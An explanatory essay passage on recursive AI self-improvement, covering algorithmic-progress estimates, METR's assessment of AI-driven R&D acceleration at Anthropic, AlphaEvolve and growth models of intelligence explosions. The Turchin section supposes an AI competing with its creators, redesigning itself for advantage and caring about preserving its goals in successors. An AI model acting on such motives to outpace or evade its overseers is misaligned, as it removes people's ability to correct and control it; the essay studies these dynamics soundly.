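| Change | Estimated gain at 2023 budgets | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTM to transformer | 352 times | 72% |
| Rebalancing size and data | 3.7 times | 16% |
| Smaller changes | 2.6 times | 12% |
| All together | about 3,360 times | 100% |

These figures extrapolate from small experiments to about 100,000 times as much computation. Changing the gap between the two exponents by up to a quarter in either direction gives totals from 485 to 35,860, though the two large changes still account for most of the total. The total is also 6.5 times smaller than the earlier estimate of 22,000. Better data or many untested small inventions might explain the difference. Even if small inventions explained all of it, the two large changes would still make up about 72% of the larger total.

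This is evidence against Hanson's view that progress comes mostly from many small insights, at least for the design of language models. The smooth curves that people often cite for his view are weaker evidence than they look. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) quotes a study by Katja Grace, which found that improvements in fields such as chess, Go and physics simulation tended to be incremental and fairly smooth. But a single invention can also produce a smooth curve if its benefit grows with computation and computation grows every year. Gundlach and colleagues give an example in which the same series of transformers improves by 63% a year compared with LSTMs and not at all compared with ordinary transformers.

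A redesign of this kind benefits only someone with enough computation. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme case in which better algorithms raise capability only until they make full use of the available computation. In that case, an AI that invented a successor to the transformer might have to wait for larger computers to get most of the benefit.

### Data, reasoning and the recent Claude models

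The share of small changes looks larger in studies that include data. Patel and Han (2026), in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained small models on every pairing of published designs and public text collections from 2019 to 2025. The newest text gave a 12.0-fold gain over the oldest, while the newest design gave a 3.7-fold gain. Much of the improvement in data came from collecting more of the web and filtering it better. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt observed that automated researchers could find many such improvements just by testing them.

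They started from GPT-2, which is already a transformer, so the comparison leaves out the largest step, the move to transformers. They also warn that filtering training data may matter less for big models, which have enough capacity to learn from mixed material. They think the design changes were valuable mainly for letting people train much larger models without training becoming unstable, which a test at a fixed, small scale cannot measure.

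Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated the overall rate instead. They combined the results of 38 benchmarks into one score and modelled it as

score = k × log(computation) + b

where b stands for the quality of the algorithms. From three families of models they estimated that k is about 0.168, and b rose by about 0.297 a year in leading models. The computation needed for a given score therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year. The families gave very different answers, from no reduction to 50 times. The method also assumes that k stays the same, so that a better algorithm helps equally at every scale, which is what Gundlach and colleagues found to be false for the transformer. It puts every kind of improvement into b and so can't separate one redesign from a hundred adjustments.

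In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on his article, gives figures that narrow down where the gains came from. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same error after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, but they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's version of a combined benchmark index. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 also had nearly equal errors but scored 127 and 149.

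The difference must come mostly from the stage after pretraining, when developers use reinforcement learning to reward a model for solving problems. This stage produced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures of capability and attributed the acceleration to these models. Reasoning models may therefore be another large step. But "algorithmic progress" in Kaplan's sense includes both the new kind of training and every later refinement of it, and his figures don't separate the two.

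### How much of the transformer was theory

The transformer is the best evidence that redesign can be powerful, and its inventors explained many of their choices. In *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), Ashish Vaswani and seven co-authors, most of them at Google, addressed a known weakness of recurrent networks such as the LSTM. These networks process text one word at a time, so a computer can't process all the words of a training example in parallel. Many translation systems already combined a recurrent network with "attention", which lets the network draw directly on the relevant words elsewhere in the text. Jakob Uszkoreit proposed dropping the recurrent part and using attention alone.

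The paper supports this with an argument that doesn't depend on experiments. A recurrent network needs n sequential steps to process a text of n words, and information may have to pass through all of them to get from the first word to the last. With attention, each layer can connect any two words in one step and process all the words in parallel, but the number of comparisons grows as n², which was acceptable for sentences.

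Theory also guided one of the details. Attention compares two words by multiplying two lists of d numbers and adding the products. If the numbers are independent, with an average of 0 and a variance of 1, the sum has a variance of d, so long lists give very large values. "Attention Is All You Need" suggests that these values may make learning stall, and it divides the sum by √d to bring the variance back to 1.

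They settled other details by trying them. The model compares words in several parallel "heads", and versions with one head or too many did worse on translation. They chose a wave-like pattern to mark the positions of words because they thought it would help the model with relative positions. When they had the model learn the positions instead, the results were nearly identical. A note on contributions credits Niki Parmar with designing, tuning and evaluating "countless model variants".

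The transformer's central idea was a deliberate redesign, which experiments then shaped and confirmed. "Attention Is All You Need" predicted faster training and easier learning of long-range connections, but not that the transformer's advantage would keep growing for years as computation increased. That growth accounts for most of the transformer's measured value.

Rebalancing was also deliberate, but it was based on a formula fitted to measurements, not a theory of why networks learn. Some of the smaller changes had even less theoretical basis. In a 2020 paper, Noam Shazeer, another of the transformer's inventors, introduced the activation function that gave the 17% gain. He offered no explanation of why it worked and attributed its success to "divine benevolence". *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) finds this pattern across the field. AI researchers can measure a system,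 change it and measure it again far more easily than, say, medical researchers can, so performance has advanced without a mature theory.

### The bitter lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued that AI researchers have repeatedly overestimated the value of their own insight. They built their knowledge of chess, speech or vision into programs, which helped at first, but general methods that could use more computation later overtook those programs. The computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997 relied on a massive search through possible moves, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. Sutton reasoned that because computation keeps getting cheaper, a method that improves with computation will eventually beat one that depends on fixed knowledge. He named search and learning as the two methods that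 seem to scale without limit.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within days, in *A Better Lesson*, that people were still contributing insight. The networks that had transformed image recognition were general learners, but their designers had built in the fact that an object stays the same when it moves across a picture. They had put their ingenuity into the architecture rather than rules about what objects look like.

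The transformer fits Sutton's account in that it made better use of computation and removed the built-in assumption that a network should process language in order. But an LSTM is also a general learning method, and it falls further behind the transformer with every increase in scale. The choice of general method can therefore matter more as computation grows, and in this case someone had to invent the better one.

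Sutton's lesson is about what to put into an AI system, and he does not say that researchers should find their learning methods by trial and error. A self-modifying AI that followed the lesson would redesign how it learns and searches, and would put little effort into writing facts about the world into its code.

### Twenty small gains in two days

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, the researcher behind nanoGPT, tested how far an AI agent could get with small changes alone. He gave a coding agent the training program for a small language model. The agent repeatedly changed the program, trained the model for up to five minutes and kept the change if the model's prediction error fell. Fortune (2026) reports that the system, called "autoresearch", ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements, which together cut the time needed to train a larger model by 11% (from 2.02 hours to 1.80,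 according to gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026)).

If 20 equal changes multiply to a gain of 11%, each is worth about 0.5%, because 1.0052^20 is about 1.11. A tenfold gain would then take

ln 10 / ln 1.0052 ≈ 440

changes of the same size, provided that they were independent. The times in hours give a slightly better result, since a run that takes 1.80 hours instead of 2.02 is 12% faster, and about 400 changes would be enough. At the same rate of success, the agent would need some 14,000 experiments, or about 40 days.

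The difficulty is finding 400 changes as good as the first 20. Karpathy had already tuned the program by hand and was surprised by how much the agent found, but some of the gain probably came from settings he had left alone. Once a setting is at its best value, adjusting it further gains nothing. The overlap that Gundlach and colleagues measured suggests that later changes may also correct the same weakness as earlier ones.

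Even a modest decline in the gain from each set of changes would put a tenfold speed-up out of reach. If each new set of 20 changes gave half the gain of the previous set, measured on a logarithmic scale, the total speed-up would never exceed 26%, however long the agent ran. For the total to reach tenfold, each set would have to give at least 95% as much as the one before.

Short tests on small models also favour changes that help immediately. An invention like the transformer may look only modestly useful at that scale, and another might even lower the score but do better in larger models. An agent could look for such inventions by training each candidate at several sizes and comparing how fast the error falls as size increases. Gundlach and colleagues detected the transformer's better scaling exponent this way, with three days of final experiments on eight processors. However, they already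 knew which architecture to test and had good settings for it, which the inventor of a new architecture would have to find first.

The agent was also improving a much weaker model than the one it ran on, so these improvements did not make the agent a better researcher.

### Evolution and revolution

*Levels of Self-Improvement in AI and their Implications for AI Safety* (Turchin, 2018) separates evolutionary from revolutionary self-improvement by how deep the changes go. In the evolutionary style, an AI learns more, gets more computing power, upgrades modules and writes new subroutines. Its capabilities rise smoothly, and the changes mostly affect the outer parts of the system. In the revolutionary style, it changes its architecture, its goals or its "master algorithm", the main principle of its thinking. Turchin expects revolutions to produce most of the gains. Each revolution also makes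 new small improvements possible, so the two styles would alternate. The transformer and the years of refinement after it fit this description well.

He still expects an AI to prefer evolution, mainly because it is safer for the AI. A program that rewrites its core while running may crash. If it builds a new version separately, it has to make sure that the new version shares its goals and will let itself be switched off if something is wrong. A revolution also takes time to prepare and test, and its consequences are harder to foresee.

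Crashing is a small danger for today's agents because they edit copies of themselves and can go back to an earlier version. The risk that the new version will have different goals is more serious when that version is a neural network, but this gives an AI a reason for caution only if the AI recognises the risk and cares about keeping its goals.

Small improvements can also be hard to confirm by testing. Turchin gives the example of a chess program expected to be 1% better than its predecessor, which might mean winning 5,050 of 10,000 games against it. If every game had a winner, two equally good programs would produce a result at least that favourable to the newer one about 16% of the time. Cutting that chance to about 2% would take some 40,000 games. The number of games needed is inversely proportional to the square of the improvement, so a change ten times smaller needs a hundred times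 as many. Measures such as prediction error are less noisy than wins and losses, but the same rule applies to them.

Turchin also calculates that small gains could be enough for superintelligence. He counts about 30 kinds of improvement, supposes that each doubles the AI's power, and gets a total gain of 2^30, or more than a billion. This assumes the gains are independent. If they overlapped as much as the changes between the LSTM and the modern transformer did in small models, the total would be about a million. Both figures depend on the guess that every kind of improvement doubles the AI's power.

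Turchin makes an exception for a young AI that has to compete with its creators or with other AIs. Such an AI would urgently need large gains and might risk a radical redesign, though he expects many to fail. A mature AI with no rivals could make slow, safe changes. Bostrom described the opposite order, with trial and error first and redesign later, because he was considering what an AI would be able to do, while Turchin was considering what it would want to do. If both are right, an AI would have the strongest motive to redesign itself early on, when it understood itself least.

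## How far AI systems now design their successors

Current AI systems come closest to redesigning themselves inside AI companies, where staff use the latest model to help develop the next one. People still make the main decisions, so no AI is making the choice Turchin imagined between small changes and a revolution. But AI now does so much of the work that it seems to be speeding up the whole process.

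### One round of model development

A round of model development begins with a research question, such as whether a different optimizer would help the next model learn faster. Researchers test it on small models, which need so little computing power that they can run many experiments. If a change helps at several model sizes, they may add it to the training recipe, which specifies the architecture, data, learning settings and reinforcement learning tasks for the full model. The main training run then uses many computers for months. Finally, the company tests what the new model can do and whether it is safe to release.

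The table shows a typical division of labour, though it varies between companies and projects.

| Stage | What AI does | What people still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a question | Suggests ideas and reviews earlier results | Which questions to pursue, and how much computing power each gets |
| Running experiments | Writes the code, starts the runs, analyses the results | The goal, and whether to believe the result |
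| Changing the recipe | Tunes settings and proposes some design changes | Which changes go into the full model |
| Training | Writes supporting code and helps find faults | When to start, stop or go back |
| Testing | Runs and scores many of the tests | Which tests matter, and whether to release the model |

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes engineers who direct and review the work while Claude writes the code. Claude agents can also run code and delegate hours of work to other agents. Anthropic expects that agents might one day build and train models themselves, which it calls "closing the loop". Each model already helps people make the next, which is recursive self-improvement in the loose sense, the kind Yampolskiy calls indirect.

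How much of a round people can hand over to a model depends partly on how long a task the model can finish unaided. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, tests this with tasks rated by how long they take a skilled person. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models succeed half the time on tasks of up to 27 hours, if the answers can be checked.

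Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that such tests overstate what the models can do, because tasks that a program can mark are tidier than real research. He cites data from inside OpenAI and Google, where AI handles much shorter tasks. He uses an 80% success rate for OpenAI's data, while METR's 27 hours is based on a 50% rate. A higher rate always gives shorter tasks, so the figures are not directly comparable. But he also finds that task length at OpenAI grew more slowly between June and October 2026 than forecast, which the choice of success rate doesn't easily explain.

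### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most detailed outside evidence on a whole company comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time employees, studied Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026. They took no payment, but Anthropic gave them free use of its models. They interviewed about 15 employees and saw internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers, spending on AI agents and which employees had contributed to which advances. In return, Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published version, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

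METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

Outsiders cannot use some of the models behind this figure. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three, called Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, whose training ended between July and October. Anthropic had earlier published an estimate of 1.7 in its documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's estimate is higher because it includes the newer models.

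The result also depends on the method of analysis, and other choices gave METR anything from 1.1 to 2.9. When it included models from all developers, it got 1.4. METR suggests this number may be lower because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. If the earlier figures were too low, part of the apparent acceleration comes from that error.

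Most of the METR staff on the project concluded that in October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3, and they still disagreed among themselves. The index favours tasks with checkable answers, so progress on open-ended work may have been slower. However, METR notes that the index has sometimes risen more slowly than the models' real-world effects.

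Anthropic's own public estimate had been lower. The public version of its August risk report described the speed-up from AI as considerable but less than twofold. METR, which also read the private version, discusses both in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below twofold. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. It concluded that the public report had understated the acceleration, and that the models Anthropic had in July might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

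### Separating AI's effect from computing power

A company's models can improve faster without any help from AI if the company buys more computers, hires more researchers or finds a good new training method. METR examined the computing power behind Anthropic's models and is confident that their improvement did not speed up because of faster growth in training compute.

If so, everything else must have sped up by more than the total did. Let g be the old rate of progress, and let c be the part of it that came from growth in training compute. If c has stayed the same while total progress has risen to 1.9g, the rest has grown by a factor of

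(1.9g − c) / (g − c)

If computing power used to account for a quarter of progress, the factor is 1.65/0.75, or 2.2. If it accounted for half, the factor is 1.4/0.5, or 2.8. Kaplan attributes most of the progress in recent Claude models to better algorithms, which would put the factor towards the lower end of this range.

Attributing the acceleration to AI is much less certain than ruling out training compute. METR guesses that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. If the pace of progress rose from 1 to 1.9, AI would account for 0.72 of the increase, and without it Anthropic would still be progressing about 1.18 times as fast as before. METR relied partly on interviews and surveys, which were consistent with AI having doubled the pace. It thinks that other causes played a large part in late 2025 and that AI's share has grown since. Reasoning models, to which Epoch AI attributed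 an earlier acceleration across the industry, are an example of such a cause, because a new kind of training can raise scores quickly whether people or AI invent it.

METR's finding on computing power is about training, but AI agents also need computers to run and to carry out experiments. A company that gives its agents ten times as many processors may get more research done even if the agents are no more capable. Some of the acceleration that METR credits to AI may therefore come from spending more on computing power.

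Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by helping people, and much less through work it does entirely by itself, though METR saw some signs that this would soon change. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarised METR's conclusion by saying that AI "can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own" (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

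### Why twelvefold productivity may mean twofold progress

Anthropic's staff gave much higher figures for their own work. In informal Slack polls, those using the best internal model in October said on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5, according to the Indian Express.

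METR considered the polls very weak evidence. According to Infobae, this was partly because people had answered with little effort and partly because speeding up individuals does not speed up a company by the same amount. In a May review, METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its sample size, coarse questions and framing, and had cited its own research on how badly people judge such effects. In METR's 2025 randomised trial, experienced software developers believed that AI tools had made them about 20% faster, but they had actually taken 19% longer. Tools have improved a lot since then, but the trial is still a good reason to distrust self-reports.

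Even an accurate figure of 12 could go with a much smaller gain for the company. Suppose that half of the time between an idea and a usable result goes on work that AI makes 12 times faster, while the other half goes on waiting for training runs that AI cannot shorten. The whole process then becomes

1 / (0.5 + 0.5/12) ≈ 1.85

times as fast. With infinitely fast AI, it would only double. The example assumes that researchers cannot use the waiting time for other projects, which in practice they often can.

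Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* examines what an earlier claim of fourfold productivity would mean. Read straightforwardly, the claim means that Anthropic would be indifferent between having its AI and having no AI but a technical staff who could each do four hours of work in one, including thinking, writing and meetings. The author thought it very unlikely that AI was worth that much. An employee who has just watched Claude finish a week's programming in an afternoon is probably judging the gain by the programming alone rather than by the whole job.

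Counting lines of code raises a similar problem. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers each produced about eight times as many lines of code a day as they had before AI agents. Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity because it measures quantity, not quality. METR researcher Thomas Kwa still thinks the figure is informative about research speed, but says others at METR disagree.

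His argument starts from the same kind of bottleneck. If engineers used to spend half their time on coding, and every piece of useful code still needed the same amount of other work, then even instant coding could only double their output. An eightfold rise could therefore mean that AI was speeding up the other work too, or that engineers now write a lot of code that is worth less. One reader replied that easier coding lets a team test more product ideas without finding good ones any more often.

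### What it means for Claude to lead

Anthropic also estimated in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development. The estimate soon became part of the argument over whether Anthropic is sincere in calling for a slowdown. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, reproduces a list in which Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, cites the estimate alongside Anthropic's heavy spending on accelerating AI research.

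The figure needs careful reading, because an AI can lead a task without having chosen it. If a researcher asks Claude to find out why a training run is unstable, and Claude plans the investigation, runs it and reports back, Claude has led the task in an ordinary sense. But the researcher decided that the instability matters and will decide what to do about it. A share of tasks is also different from a share of progress, since thousands of routine investigations may contribute less than one decision about the architecture.

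In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced an internal goal of building an automated "research intern" by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. The Indian Express quotes OpenAI as saying it is "making strong progress" towards the 2028 goal, described as a model that can advance deep learning and alignment. Unlike an intern, a researcher has to recognise which problems are worth working on, so only the 2028 system would take over the first stage of the loop, where people now choose the questions.

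### The fall in pretraining loss

A different kind of evidence appeared in November 2026. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published measurements of how well its base models predict text that they have not seen, in this case OpenAI's own code. A model reads the text one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word) and gives a probability to each possible next token. If the tokens that actually came next had the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the log-perplexity is

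L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

GPT-3.5 had a pretraining loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, where a lower value means better prediction. Since e^(−0.91) is about 0.40, GPT-4 typically gave the right token a probability of about 40%. The model that began to produce what Pachocki calls groundbreaking results in mathematics had a loss of about 0.76, which corresponds to about 47%.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's data for METR. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. A fall from 0.91 to 0.76 would take almost seven years at the earlier rate and about one year at the later rate.

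OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and only "in a smaller part to automation", so it does not take the acceleration as a sign that AI has begun to improve itself. METR's judgement that AI caused most of the acceleration at Anthropic does not contradict this, because it concerns another company and a different measure.

*gw's Shortform* (2026), by a pseudonymous LessWrong writer, gives an explanation that doesn't require any help from AI. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model known as Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. According to gw, OpenAI had also failed to scale up its pretraining during those two years. Once it solved that problem, it could then apply the accumulated research and use much larger training runs in quick succession. The writer does not claim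 to know that this happened, but calls it the hypothesis that others have to beat.

The fall in pretraining loss in 2026 may look steeper after the slow years before it because ideas that might have reduced the loss gradually in 2024 and 2025 all took effect in 2026. The earlier slow decline also had little to do with how capable the models were. thezvi observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although GPT-5.2 came almost three years later and was far more capable. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came after pretraining, so this measure leaves it out.

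The data may also be flawed. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. The new one tends to use longer tokens, which are harder to predict, so uncorrected measurements would understate progress around that time and exaggerate the contrast with 2026. The philosopher Toby Ord suspected that the curve's shape came from how OpenAI measured it, and OpenAI acknowledges that its test text is small. thezvi doubts that measurement problems explain the whole change. A change of tokenizer in 2024 would not explain why the loss fell so quickly among the 2026 models.

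### Assistance, automated search and redesign

Most of the evidence so far is of AI assisting people, who set the goal and judge the result. AI has also improved parts of the training process through automated search. The best-documented case is AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025.

AlphaEvolve works much like the Darwin Gödel Machine, but it edits other programs instead of its own scaffold. An engineer supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change and writes a second program that scores the result. Google's Gemini models then propose edits, and AlphaEvolve tests each new version and builds on the promising ones.

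Google used AlphaEvolve to speed up a kernel, a small program that performs one basic operation on an AI chip. This kernel multiplied large tables of numbers during Gemini's training. It had to divide the tables into blocks, and the best block size depended on the shape of the tables. AlphaEvolve searched for a rule to choose the size, using half of a collection of realistic shapes for the search and the other half to check the result. The rule it found made the kernel 23% faster on average and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. AlphaEvolve took days to do work that might have taken engineers months.

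Saving 1% of a very large training bill saves a lot of money, but it is a small step in a loop of self-improvement. Judging by the two percentages, the kernel took up only about 5% of training time, so even an infinitely fast version could have saved no more than that. If each new Gemini found one further saving of 1%, it would take 69 generations to halve the training time. The change also made training cheaper without altering Gemini's design, and the improved model could help with the next search only months later, once Google had trained it.

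A more recent test by METR gave AI agents more freedom over the training recipe. The test, described in The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible. Since May 2024, contestants had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to less than two, in 82 steps. METR estimated that a 1% speed-up took people about 16 hours of work, mostly on ideas that failed, and cost about $2,500.

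Six AI models each started from a record set in March 2026, with up to $10,000 to spend. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 found no improvements that held up under careful checking. GPT-5.5 improved on the record by about 1% and Opus 4.8 by about 1.5%. The contest's organiser thought about 70% of the models' ideas could in principle go into the project, but many were not very original. He did praise one low-level optimisation from GPT-5.5 as clever.

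Karpathy's autoresearch agent had found larger gains, but it started from a program that far fewer people had worked on. The NanoGPT contestants had already made most of the easy improvements to theirs. Companies now have much stronger models, so the NanoGPT result is out of date as a measure of what AI can do. It is still one of the few public comparisons of AI and people at changing a training recipe where somebody checked the gains and measured the cost.

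An AI has redesigned its successor only if it came up with a change to the core design and that change went into the next model. Xu and colleagues' system met the first condition but not the second. The nearest thing to public evidence for both is a footnote in which OpenAI reports "meaningful design contributions coming from AI" in its most recent models. OpenAI does not name the contributions or say how much they helped. They could range from better layer sizes to a new kind of layer, and a model might have found them by reasoning or by running thousands of small experiments and selecting the best results.

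METR saw material on this question at Anthropic, including internal documents about autonomous research contributions and the history of the company's algorithmic efficiency. It submitted an assessment of about 100 pages, and Anthropic then cut parts of it. McCandlish accepts that the cuts make METR's work harder to check. He defends them because details of what is driving the acceleration are commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. But those details would show whether AI had done more than help people make many small improvements.

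Publishing all the evidence might not settle the matter either. METR says that much of what was removed had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to fit it together. For now, the public has to rely on METR's judgement more than METR thinks ideal. Readers cannot tell from the published benchmark scores whether Claude designed a new architecture or people made many small adjustments with its help.

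## What makes a self-improvement loop accelerate

METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before. That is consistent with either a loop that will keep accelerating or one that has sped up once and will settle at its new pace. The outcome depends on how much each gain helps produce the next. Researchers usually study this with a simple equation, in which a deliberate redesign and a lucky variant count the same if they have the same effect on later progress.

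### The power-law model

Let A stand for an AI system's capability, or for how efficiently it uses computing power. The usual model is

dA/dt = kA^r

Here dA/dt is the speed of improvement and k is a constant. The returns parameter, r, sets how strongly that speed depends on A, the capability already reached. Doubling A doubles the speed when r = 1, raises it by only 41% when r = 0.5, and raises it by 130% when r = 1.2.

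Dividing both sides by A gives the proportional growth rate, g = kA^(r−1), and three kinds of behaviour follow:

- If r is below 1, g falls as A rises, so each doubling takes longer than the last.
- If r is exactly 1, g never changes and A grows exponentially.
- If r is above 1, g rises with A. Each doubling takes less time than the last, and A reaches infinity on a finite date, which mathematicians call a singularity.

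In the last case, solving the equation gives the time left before the blow-up:

time left = 1 / ((r − 1)g)

If g is 1 per year, growth in the model becomes infinite after five years when r = 1.2 and after twenty years when r = 1.05. Yudkowsky's example of engineers who run on the chips they design corresponds to r = 2.

Toby Ord, in Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), is not sure that anyone in the field expects a real system to reach infinity. Something would stop it first, but the equation could still describe a large rise in capability well, just as an exponential curve describes the early growth of a population that will later run out of food.

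### Duplicated work and harder ideas

The economist Charles Jones proposed a model of innovation in 1995 that gives r a more concrete meaning:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

L is the number of researchers and δ their productivity. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, accounts for researchers repeating each other's work or getting in each other's way. If λ is 0.5, twice as many researchers make progress only 41% faster. The exponent β reflects how much harder ideas become to find. If β is 0.4 and the number of researchers stays the same, the proportional growth rate falls by about 24% each time A doubles.

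A human workforce of constant size would therefore make slower and slower proportional progress. AI researchers differ because better algorithms let a company run more of them. Suppose that AI can do all the research, and that A measures how much research labour each unit of computing power supplies. With C units of computing power, L = CA, and the model becomes

dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

If C stays fixed, this reduces to the first equation with r = 1 + λ − β, so progress accelerates if λ is greater than β. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, for example, doubling efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers, which makes research 52% faster. Further improvements also become harder to find, which cancels most of this gain, but the proportional growth rate still rises by about 15%.

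### What a redesign changes

Suppose an AI invents an architecture that immediately makes it ten times as efficient. If r is 0.8, its proportional growth rate falls to 10^(−0.2), or 63%, of its former value. Its absolute rate of improvement is about six times as high as before, but every further doubling takes longer. If r is 1.2, the proportional growth rate rises by 58% and the time left before the blow-up shrinks to 63% of what it was, so five years become just over three.

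In both cases the invention only moves the system further along the curve it was already following. Twenty additions of about 12% each would bring it to the same point. A large redesign therefore doesn't determine whether the loop accelerates, even if the AI understood exactly why it would work, unless it raises r or keeps r above 1 when r would otherwise have fallen.

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, separates the pace of a loop from its tendency to amplify gains. He borrows the idea of a reproduction number from the study of epidemics and defines it as

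R = χa / σ

where a is how strongly better AI raises the productivity of research, χ is the share of that benefit that survives testing and reaches the next system, and σ is the rate at which research gets harder. Above R = 1, the effect of a small improvement grows from one development cycle to the next. Hiring more people or buying more computers can make progress faster without changing R, so rapid progress is not proof of a self-amplifying loop. A self-amplifying loop can also start too slowly for anyone to notice.

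Burtsev's model limits the capability that each research paradigm can reach. His main scenarios use σ = 2/(X − x), where x is capability on a logarithmic scale and X is the limit, so research gets much harder as x approaches X. If χa is 4 and X is 1, R is 2 at x = 0 and falls to 1 by x = 0.5, where amplification stops. If a new architecture then raises X to 2, R jumps to 3, and amplification can continue until x reaches 1.5.

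In this example, the redesign restarts the loop even if it brings no immediate gain, because it makes new small improvements possible, as Turchin expected revolutions to do. The model doesn't require anyone to understand the new architecture in advance, so trial and error would also work if it could produce one.

A loop made of small additions might accelerate for a while and then stall, which *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* calls a "growth spurt". AI may be able to improve only some of the processes involved in training, and the others would limit the total gain. Some parts also have little room to improve. For example, a kernel that already uses half of a chip's capacity can get at most twice as fast. The paper's nine economists expect AI to help most with work that is easy to check, such as making a finished model run faster, and less with new architectures. If they are right,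 the parts that need redesign are the most likely to hold the loop back.

### Rounds that cannot shrink to nothing

In the smooth equation, every gain begins to help at once. In practice, someone or something has to build the improved system before it can do any research. Ord calls the time for one trip around the loop the generation time, and shows that whether growth can reach infinity depends more on this time than on the size of the gains.

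If every round takes at least some minimum time, only a finite number of rounds can happen before any given date, and each adds a finite amount, so A stays finite. For example, if each round adds A² to A, then A goes from 2 to 6, 42, 1,806 and then more than three million. This is far faster than exponential growth, but it doesn't produce the singularity that the smooth model would give.

A singularity, meaning growth to infinity by a finite date, requires generation times that add up to a finite total and gains that add up to an infinite one. If round n takes 2/n years, the generation times are 2 years, 1 year, 8 months, 6 months and so on. They keep getting shorter, but their total grows without limit, which rules out a singularity however large the gains are.

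Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, gave an example in 1985 that meets both requirements. Like Yudkowsky's engineers, his AI researchers speed up along with the computers they improve, so each doubling takes half as long as the last. If the first takes two years, the total is

2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 4 years

Now suppose that no round can take less than three months, perhaps because a factory needs that long to make new chips.

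| Doublings completed | Years needed, no minimum | Years needed, three-month minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 3.75 | 3.75 |
| 5 | 3.875 | 4 |
| 8 | 3.98 | 4.75 |
| 12 | 3.999 | 5.75 |

The two histories are identical for the first 3.75 years. After that, the computers with the minimum time per round double in speed every three months, which is exponential growth. Before the limit took effect, the gain in each round was proportional to A and the time was proportional to 1/A, so the rate of improvement was proportional to A², and r in the power law was 2. With the time fixed, the rate is proportional to A, so r is 1.

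Doubling every three months is still a sixteenfold improvement each year. Ord also points out that AI could make progress dangerously fast without changing the shape of the curve. If AI made everything happen ten times as fast, each year would bring a decade of progress at the human pace.

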